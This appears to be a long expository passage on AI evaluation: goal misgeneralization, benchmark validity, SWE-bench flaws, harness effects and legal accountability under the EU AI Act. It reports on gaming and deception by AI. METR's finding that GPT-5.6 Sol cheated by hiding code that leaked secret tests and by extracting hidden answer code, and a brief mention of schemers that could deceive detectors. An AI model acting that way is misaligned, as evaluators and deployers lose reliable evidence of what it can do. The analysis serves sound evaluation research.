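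To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the probes used raw weights, whereas the work that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize used activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it runs. The probes' failure also doesn't show that the information is absent, since a better probe might find it.

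Langosco and colleagues tried a simpler internal method on CoinRun, highlighting the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This agrees with the other evidence about the critic, but the researchers found it hard to tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate, and the highlighting didn't rule out that the coin mattered too.

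Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe how systems behave in realistic simulations, without assuming that the systems have an internal goal. This avoids having to define a goal in advance. But it has the same weakness as every behavioural test, because a simulation contains only the situations that somebody thought to include, and people may later use the systems quite differently.

### Proposed remedies

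More varied training is the best-supported remedy, as the experiments with coins and monsters show, but someone has to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its developers would not have thought to include a pandemic in its training. The user had always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant keeps booking tables after she starts to prefer video calls.

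Armstrong and colleagues proposed a way to find the ambiguity automatically. Their system explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards, and compared them with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person then looked at two pictures, one for each candidate, and picked the one that showed success. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A version that pursued the average of both rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

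The paper's subtitle goes too far in claiming to have solved goal misgeneralization. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, although some of those misses may be due to monsters rather than a wrong goal. It was also allowed to explore levels of the new kind before the test. The researchers were testing their own company's proprietary algorithm on a single game with two obvious candidate goals. Listing the candidates is much harder for an assistant that handles someone's whole social life.

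Shah and colleagues discuss the related idea of keeping many models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. In the melanoma program, if a model that relies on rulers disagreed with one that relies on the mole, the photograph would go to a dermatologist. If the program may act only when all the models agree, it could end up sending almost every photograph to the dermatologist. Letting the models vote avoids this, but then the answer depends on how much weight each model gets.

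None of these methods would reliably catch a schemer, a system that behaves well only to protect another goal, because it would also behave well in the varied training levels as long as it believed they were training. Shah and colleagues suggest that methods that examine a system's internals could help most here, because the system must in some sense know that its plans are unwelcome, and a detector might pick up that knowledge. They add that training against such a detector could produce a system that deceives the detector as well.

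## What a test score shows about fitness for purpose

People who buy an AI system usually can't retrain it or examine how it works inside, and few have time to design their own tests, so they rely on scores published by others. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer patients' questions about moles, and a company reports that its model answers 90% of the questions on a medical licensing exam correctly. But the hospital needs to know whether patients who follow the model's advice will see a doctor when they should.

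### From a score to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some quality. Researchers then use the score to support a claim about that quality. The table shows these steps for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and for the hospitals' case.

| | GSM8K | Licensing exam |
|---|---|---|
| Quality claimed | Mathematical reasoning in several steps | Medical reasoning |
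| Task | Short answers to grade-school word problems | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| Metric | Share of answers that exactly match the right one | Share of questions with the right option chosen |
| Conclusion drawn | The model can reason | The model can advise patients |

A model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, may not show how well it reasons. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that reasons well may misread a question or get a sum wrong. Models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, so some of their right answers may come from memory. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

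Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a score supports such claims. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held that the issue arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of a quality they can't measure directly. The melanoma program largely avoids this issue because of the biopsies, but nothing comparable settles whether a model has "medical reasoning".

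Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators may confuse a criterion, such as correctness or coherence, with the metric they use to measure it. If the hospitals treat "medical reasoning" as another name for the exam score, they can no longer ask whether the exam is a good test of medical reasoning.

### Four kinds of validity

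A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the quality it is meant to measure. AIME, a mathematics contest that supplies questions for some benchmarks, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A medical licensing exam may have a similar gap, because each question supplies the relevant facts about the patient, while real patients leave facts out and the model has to ask for them.

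A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests meant to measure the same trait, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with scores on tests of different traits. If the exam ranks models in much the same order as another test of medical reasoning, that is evidence of convergent validity. But if a vocabulary test also produces that order, both medical tests may be measuring vocabulary.

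The hospitals care most about predictive validity, which is how well scores forecast later performance. To check it, they could try five models on 200 patients each and compare the advice with a dermatologist's. If the models with the best exam scores also give the best advice, the exam has predictive validity for this use, though it might have none for another. Similarly, the algorithm that health systems used to select patients for extra care predicted costs well but health badly.

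A test can have one kind of validity without the others. Two benchmarks with the same flaw may give similar results, so convergence alone is weak evidence of validity. A test could also predict the quality of advice for reasons nobody understands. The hospitals could use such a test, but they would have to check it again whenever developers changed their training methods.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

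Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to find out how carefully researchers make these inferences. A keyword search, a screening by a language model and another by 29 experts left 445 papers, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

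About 78% of the papers defined the quality to be measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the quality has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of all the papers therefore had either a contested definition or none.

A contested definition can still be useful. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, but a paper that picks one meaning at least tells readers how to interpret a high score. The right definition can also depend on who is using the test. In an example that Branford and Kraft take from Hanna Wallach and colleagues, a software engineer may test a model's mathematical ability to see how accurate it will be in an application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking, so the two may need different tests.

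Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. About 39% included questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters a good deal for small differences. Suppose one model gets 80% on a test of 500 questions and another gets 82%. If we treat the questions as a random sample and the two results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points. The second model may well be worse. (Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would usually give a narrower interval, but someone has to do the calculation.)

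Two experts read the same paper in 46 cases in the review, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review may also omit benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential. Branford and Kraft conclude from the review that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This goes too far, because a paper that doesn't discuss validity may still describe a good test, and finding out whether it does requires looking at the scores.

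### Scores that move together

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting distorted the results, which left 48.

For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models. The measure was Spearman's correlation, which, when there are no ties, is

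$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

Benchmarks that measure the same quality should correlate strongly with one another and less strongly with benchmarks that measure other qualities. Capability benchmarks met only the first condition, since reasoning benchmarks often correlated as closely with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Safety benchmarks often failed to meet even the first. Two benchmarks meant to measure bias, or two meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, often had a correlation near or below zero.

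The clearest problem cases were two bias benchmarks. One of them, BBQ, presents short social situations, for example that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters in practice because Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score companies report for new models.

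The other was DecodingTrust-Fair, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age, education, race, gender and other attributes. The score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. A model with more information about actual income inequality may produce larger differences and get a worse score. The benchmark's rankings correlated negatively with those of knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks.

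A test's form often affected model rankings more than its subject did. Rankings on BBQ's gender questions were closer to rankings on its race questions than to rankings on another benchmark's gender questions. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers also tended to give similar results, whatever they were meant to measure. A buyer who sees two such scores rise together may be seeing the effect of one grader's preferences on both.

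Some benchmarks did behave as intended. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on refusal tests, so researchers created tests of over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Models that scored well on one kind of test tended to score badly on the other, as expected if some models are more cautious than others.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that valid tests of separate capabilities could still correlate, because stronger models may be better at nearly everything. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks may likewise reflect different but reasonable ideas of safety. In either case, the hospitals learn less from a long list of scores than they might think. High marks for reasoning and for knowledge may amount to one piece of evidence, and a model that scores well on one test of bias may not score well on another.

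### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Errors in the questions can also affect a score. SWE-bench Verified, for some time a standard measure of programming ability, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released this selection in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

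Many unfair problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected other correct solutions. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

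The 59.4% error rate applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems, presumably because this public code was in their training data. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

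Flawed tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, but the two errors don't cancel out. A model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name that the tests require but the description omits, so flawed tests give it an advantage over a model that has to work from the description. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean that a model has memorized more of the answers. Earlier gains are less doubtful because most of the problems were solvable and models had plenty of room to improve.

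OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws too.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve of the form

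$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half. For a strong model that passes nearly all the short tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a few long ones.

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends on how these attempts are scored.

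| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

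Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done as requested, but it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for breaking into test software, a skill that a security team would want to know about but that the tasks weren't written to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. It may also overstate the model's ability if the model cheats mainly where it would otherwise fail.

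Even the amount of cheating isn't a fixed property of the model. METR thinks it also depends on the wording of the prompts and tasks, which fits what Zhong and colleagues found with impossible tests. In the end METR relied on other evidence. From benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that it made no changes to its conclusions because of this.)

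### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. A language model can't play directly, so it needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives results for two harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

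| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The choice of harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

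Carro and colleagues treat the settings, tools and computing budget as part of the description of what was tested. On that view, 62.7% and 99.9% are scores for two different systems that contain the same model. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with its maker's tools. A customer should look for a harness that resembles how they will run the model, which could be either of these or neither.

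Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW points out this error in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits to having made it too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with Sol.

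A published score may come from a different model than the one being sold. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the team behind Llama 4 used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

ARC Prize does not claim that a score of 99.9% means Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This difference limits the test's content validity, and a better harness can't remove that limit.

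### Passing tests and producing usable code

A benchmark could have flawless tests and a realistic harness and still not measure what people want. Programmers want code they can merge, meaning accept into a project's main code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours each. METR ran the developers' tests on the model's solutions, then had people review one solution for each of 15 tasks.

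The model passed the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. Reviewers judged that none of the 15 solutions could be merged as it stood. Four of them had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Of those four, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong.

Four passing solutions is a very small sample. If half of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of a random four were. The two projects also have unusually high standards because hundreds of people contribute to them, and a program for internal use might not need such thorough documentation. Newer models are much better programmers, so we can't tell from the study how large the gap is today. The cause found in the study is more lasting, because it is hard to write an automatic test for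 good documentation.

Code that nobody would merge can still be useful. The reviewers estimated that the four passing solutions needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per task. So the model might have saved time, if reading its code didn't take too long, but neither the 38% nor the zero measures that.

A more direct way to find out is to measure what happens when people use the system. Carro and colleagues call such studies impact evaluations and distinguish them from capability tests, because impact evaluations treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect on people's work. The 18 tasks came from an impact evaluation, a randomized trial in which METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly when they could use AI, even though the model in the trial had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's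 tests.

Outcomes are hard to measure too. METR (2026) reports that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes is no longer a clear measure of productivity. For an impact evaluation, the hospitals would have to give a random half of their patients access to the model and count how many people with a melanoma in each half saw a doctor in time. Melanoma is rare, so this would require a very large number of patients, and the company might have replaced the model before the results came in.

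### The case for benchmarks

METR notes that automatic tests run quickly, need no human review and can be reused for every new model, which is why people keep using benchmarks. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of processor time to collect their results for 53 models. By contrast, having six engineers review each of 138 problems took more than 800 reviews just to check the questions.

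Benchmarks are also repeatable. Anyone with the questions and the scoring rule can check a benchmark result, whereas two doctors may disagree about whether a model's advice is good. Researchers found many of the faults described above through such checks. But the same openness lets solutions leak into training data. OpenAI recommends more benchmarks like GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers judge the work. This approach reduces leaks, but it costs much more and may make the questions harder for outsiders to check.

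The third advantage is that benchmarks give every system the same problems. Without them, the hospitals would have to compare one company's success stories with another's. This advantage shrinks as the top systems' scores get closer together. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study that found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer separated the best models well. Ulurmak and Kurban still regard scores as useful evidence if readers allow for saturation, leaked answers and doubts about validity.

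How much validity a benchmark needs depends on the decision it informs. A developer who compares two versions of a model each morning needs a score that usually rises when the model improves, and can tolerate an occasional mistake. A hospital that lets the model advise patients needs much stronger evidence. It could use the exam as a first filter and drop a model that scores 40%, after checking that the model didn't just put its answers in the wrong format. For models near 90%, the hospital would do better to collect a few hundred questions that patients have asked and have dermatologists judge the answers.

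## Performance measures in law and in assigning responsibility

Suppose the hospitals start using the melanoma program, it classifies a melanoma as a harmless mole, and the patient dies. The family wants someone held responsible. The manufacturer points to the program's good test results.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a regulator or a journalist, can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. People therefore have to settle who answers to whom, for what and under which circumstances. The program can't be the actor. Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper, had earlier compared blaming a computer to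 blaming the bullet in a shooting.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of accountability, but it reports broad agreement on how the process runs. The actor gives an account of what it did, and the forum questions that account. The forum then reaches a judgement and may punish the actor or order a remedy, such as compensation or steps to stop the harm from happening again.

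A performance figure such as "the program caught 90% of melanomas in tests" belongs in the account because the forum needs to know it, but the figure doesn't justify anything by itself. The forum can still ask why the company counted those errors on those photographs, and it needs a standard to judge the figure against.

### Purpose and accuracy in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a company sells the melanoma program to the hospitals, the company is the provider and the hospitals are deployers.

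An intended purpose in this legal sense is a use, such as flagging moles in photographs for a dermatologist to examine. The hospitals want fewer deaths from melanoma, but the provider doesn't have to mention deaths in the stated purpose.

The Act's accuracy duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and products that already need an outside safety check under EU law. The melanoma program would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

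| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, maintain it throughout the system's life, and declare the level and the metrics in the instructions |
| Annex IV | Provider | List the metrics in the technical documentation, justify them, and give the expected accuracy overall and for specific persons or groups |
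| Article 13 | Provider | Tell deployers the intended purpose, the accuracy they can expect and the circumstances that could change it |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, use suitable input data where they control it, and monitor the system |

These duties divide responsibility between the company and the hospitals. Suppose the instructions give a sensitivity of 90% for close-up photographs of adults' skin taken with a special lens. If the hospitals use ordinary phone pictures of children's skin, the 90% figure does not apply and the hospitals have broken their duty. If they modify the program substantially, they take over the provider's duties as well.

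Most providers may assess their own compliance, but an outside body must assess some systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that national authorities will be able to impose fines of up to €15 million.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, and papers from earlier in 2026 give those dates. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). So no court has yet decided what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is.

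### What the standards leave open

EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, though it may show compliance in other ways. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards.

According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the Commission's request makes clear that accuracy in the Act means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", not the share of correct answers. This wording is narrower than Article 3, because a system can perform its task and still fail its purpose. For example, the algorithm that picked patients for extra care predicted costs well but failed its purpose. However, the request also says that any assessment of accuracy must consider risks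 to health, safety and fundamental rights, which brings some of the purpose back into the assessment.

The draft standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, is meant to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues don't expect it to set acceptable error rates, because European standards bodies tend to avoid hard questions of value and scientists don't agree on thresholds. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but it was unclear whether anyone was developing them.

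The right standard for a high-risk system depends on how people use it, so a single number for all such systems would make no sense. But without any numbers, a provider can follow every step of the procedure and still choose its own threshold, and an authority then has to decide afterward whether that choice was appropriate.

Some companies never choose a threshold. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy problems in companies' answers to AI Act compliance questionnaires. Companies may use a metric that doesn't suit the system, claim only that the system is "better than baseline", measure its accuracy only in the laboratory, or stop measuring once it is in use. The study covers nine systems, so it can't show how common these problems are. "Better than baseline" would also be a poor answer to the family, because the baseline may be terrible.

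The duty to report accuracy for "specific persons" raises another problem. Two versions of the melanoma program could each label 95% of the 4,000 test photographs correctly and still disagree on as many as 400 of them, if they make mistakes on different photographs. The label those 400 people receive would depend on which version the company happened to sell. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to consider performance for individuals, and that such disagreement is a good way to measure it. They want providers to train several models of similar accuracy, record how often the models disagree about a person, and report this to deployers. The hospitals could then send the disputed photographs to a dermatologist.

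The proposal is practical, but its reading of the law is open to doubt. "Specific persons or groups of persons" could mean the kinds of people the system is for, since nobody can state an accuracy for one future patient. Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee a right answer. If every model relies on rulers in the photographs to detect melanoma, all of them may miss the same case.

### When the provider defines both the purpose and the measure

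Under the Act, the provider describes the intended purpose, picks the metrics and usually collects the test data, so it can adjust the purpose until the measure fits. Suppose the company writes that the program is for "sorting photographs of moles that a doctor has decided to biopsy". The 4,000 test photographs then match the intended purpose, and the high precision measured on them is valid for it. The hospitals want to screen the general population, where the precision would be far lower. Because that use is outside the intended purpose, on paper the program performs well and the hospitals are misusing it.

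This tactic has legal and commercial limits. Sales materials help define the intended purpose, so the company can't advertise a screening program and then rely on a narrow sentence in the manual. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that, under the EU's guide to its product rules, providers are also responsible for conditions of use they can reasonably anticipate. A very narrow purpose also reduces the number of potential customers. Still, nothing obliges the provider to ask patients or hospitals what the program should achieve.

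American law gives the regulator more room to look beyond the provider's description. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices by their "intended use", which 21 CFR 801.4 defines as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for labelling the device. The FDA can infer that intent from labels and advertising, but also from the device's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. If the company sold its biopsy-sorting program mainly to pharmacies, the FDA could conclude that the intended use was screening. Since 2021, the regulation has specified that a company's knowledge of how doctors use its device isn't enough by itself to establish a new intended use.

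The intended use also affects what a company has to measure. The most common route to the American market requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which includes having the same intended use. This gives the company a reason to describe its program in the words used for an older device. It then has to compare its program with that device, which may or may not be good enough for patients.

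The two systems also differ in how a product may be used after it is sold. An EU deployer must use a high-risk system according to its instructions. American doctors may generally use a lawfully marketed device for other purposes if they judge this best for a patient. The company's test results may not apply to those patients, and the doctor is then largely responsible for the choice.

### Justifying a metric to outsiders

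Annex IV requires providers to justify their metrics, but as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, neither the Act nor the existing standards lay down what a justification must look like. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, offer an answer. They distinguish a concept, which is a broad idea such as fairness, from a conception, which is one specific interpretation of it. A justification has to connect the concept to a conception and the conception to a metric:

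- Explain why people need the concept in this setting. Fairness, for instance, helps people to cooperate and trust each other.
- Defend one conception as the best way to serve that need here.
- Break the conception down into things that someone can measure, and defend the choice of each.
- If the metric combines several measurements, defend the weight on each.

Publishing every available metric doesn't remove the need for this. Suppose a bank gets 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. 80 of the applicants in group A would repay a loan, as would 50 in group B. For simplicity, suppose also that the bank can tell which applicants would repay.

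| | Lend to everyone who would repay | Lend to the same number in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 80 | 65 |
| Loans to group B | 50 | 65 |
| Defaults in group A | 0 | 0 |
| Defaults in group B | 0 | 15 |

One standard fairness metric, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that gets a loan. The right-hand column does better on this metric. Another metric compares false positive rates, meaning the share of people who wouldn't repay a loan who get one. The left-hand column does better on this one, because its rate is zero for both groups, while the right-hand column's is zero for A and 30% for B. If a report lists both metrics, the reader still has to decide which one matters.

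Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take their answer from earlier work by Buijsman, which starts from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. On this view, the bank should focus on the outcome that harms the poorer group most. Simulations by Liu and colleagues suggest that this outcome is a loan people can't repay, because defaulting can leave them worse off than being refused. So the bank should compare false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, the same view may lead to a different metric, because the most damaging mistake is often missing a disease.

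A different conception of fairness can also change the metric. In health insurance, many countries want everyone to share all risks equally, so a fair premium doesn't depend on a person's health. In car insurance, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, so a young driver may fairly pay more than an older one, as long as equally risky drivers pay the same.

The loan argument is weakest in its step from concept to conception, which a bank's critics would attack. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the argument relies on the influence of Rawls's view and doesn't defend it for the case of a bank. One metric is also rarely enough. For example, handing out jobs by lottery gives everyone an equal chance but seems unfair because it ignores merit.

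For the melanoma program, a justification along these lines would start from the purpose of accuracy, which is to help doctors decide whose moles to examine. The company would then have to defend a view of how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm, and show that the program's sensitivity at the chosen threshold, on patients like the hospitals' own, reflects that view. A forum could challenge any of these steps, but it would have much less to question if the company reported only an accuracy of 95%.

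### Compliance figures as evidence of capability

Once companies have to report figures, other people will use them for purposes nobody planned. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with self-driving cars.

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when the automated system stopped driving and a human took over. Ranking the companies' safety by disengagements per mile can be misleading. Suppose one company reports 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and another reports 40 in 100,000 miles in a city centre. The second company's cars could be just as safe or safer, because they drove on much harder roads. A company can also lower its rate by telling its test drivers to take over less readily, which does not make its cars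 safer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between them.

The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes. The crash counts aren't adjusted for mileage, so a larger fleet can have more crashes even if each car is safer. Several reports may describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they learn about crashes.

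Lin and colleagues group the problems into kinds of mismatch between the data and the claim. The event counted may not represent the ability people care about, the number of opportunities for the event may be unknown, the conditions may differ, or people may record the events differently. They propose, but haven't tried out, an "evaluation contract" in which evaluators state, before comparing anything, the ability they mean, the mileage or number of users, the conditions, the comparison group, and who controls the data.

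Adjusting for mileage helps, as in a study by Kusano and colleagues that compared 7.14 million driverless miles by the company Waymo with benchmarks for human drivers. But even that is a short distance for rare events. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing no deaths in $n$ miles at the same rate is

$$e^{-n/100{,}000{,}000}$$

The chance of seeing no deaths at the human rate drops below 5% only at about 300 million miles. At that rate, one would expect 0.07 deaths in 7.14 million miles, so a record without deaths would be very weak evidence of safety. The study could provide stronger evidence about kinds of crash that happen more often.

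It also relied on mileage data that only Waymo had. Lin and colleagues see a general conflict, since the organization that knows most about a system's performance is usually the least independent. They would still include such organizations, because outsiders often can't do a good evaluation without them, but they want the methods to be open and, where possible, someone else to repeat the analysis.

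The monitoring duty in Article 26 could lead to the same mistake. A hospital that follows up every patient whose mole the program cleared will find and report missed melanomas, while a hospital that doesn't follow up will report none. Ranking the hospitals by reported misses would then make the careless one look better.

### Many hands and expected errors

Even with good figures and good justifications, the family still has to find someone to question. Cooper and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. One group may have assembled the photographs, another trained a general-purpose image network, and a third adapted it to moles. The company's managers approved the threshold, and the hospitals decided whom to screen. If the program does badly on dark skin, the cause may lie with any one of these people or with several. Companies can make the search harder by refusing outside audits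 on the grounds that their systems are trade secrets.

Developers can use a performance figure as an excuse for a system's mistakes. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, developers show that a skin cancer detector is right 94% of the time. Suppose it examines 10,000 people. If it makes 600 mistakes, the developers can reply that this is the error rate they promised. If it makes 900, they can blame the extra 300 on a bug and say that bugs are an unfortunate but normal part of software. Either way, no one answers for any particular mistake. But people chose to accept a 6% error rate when they decided that the detector was ready.

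Developers can also blame chance for a model's poor performance. Feeding a network the same training images in a different order can noticeably change how well it detects tumours, but the developers still chose to release the version they got.

There is something to be said for the developers here. Dermatologists also miss melanomas, and the law doesn't treat every miss as a wrong. A well-known American test for negligence, from an opinion by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, finds a party at fault for not taking a precaution if

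$$B < P \cdot L$$

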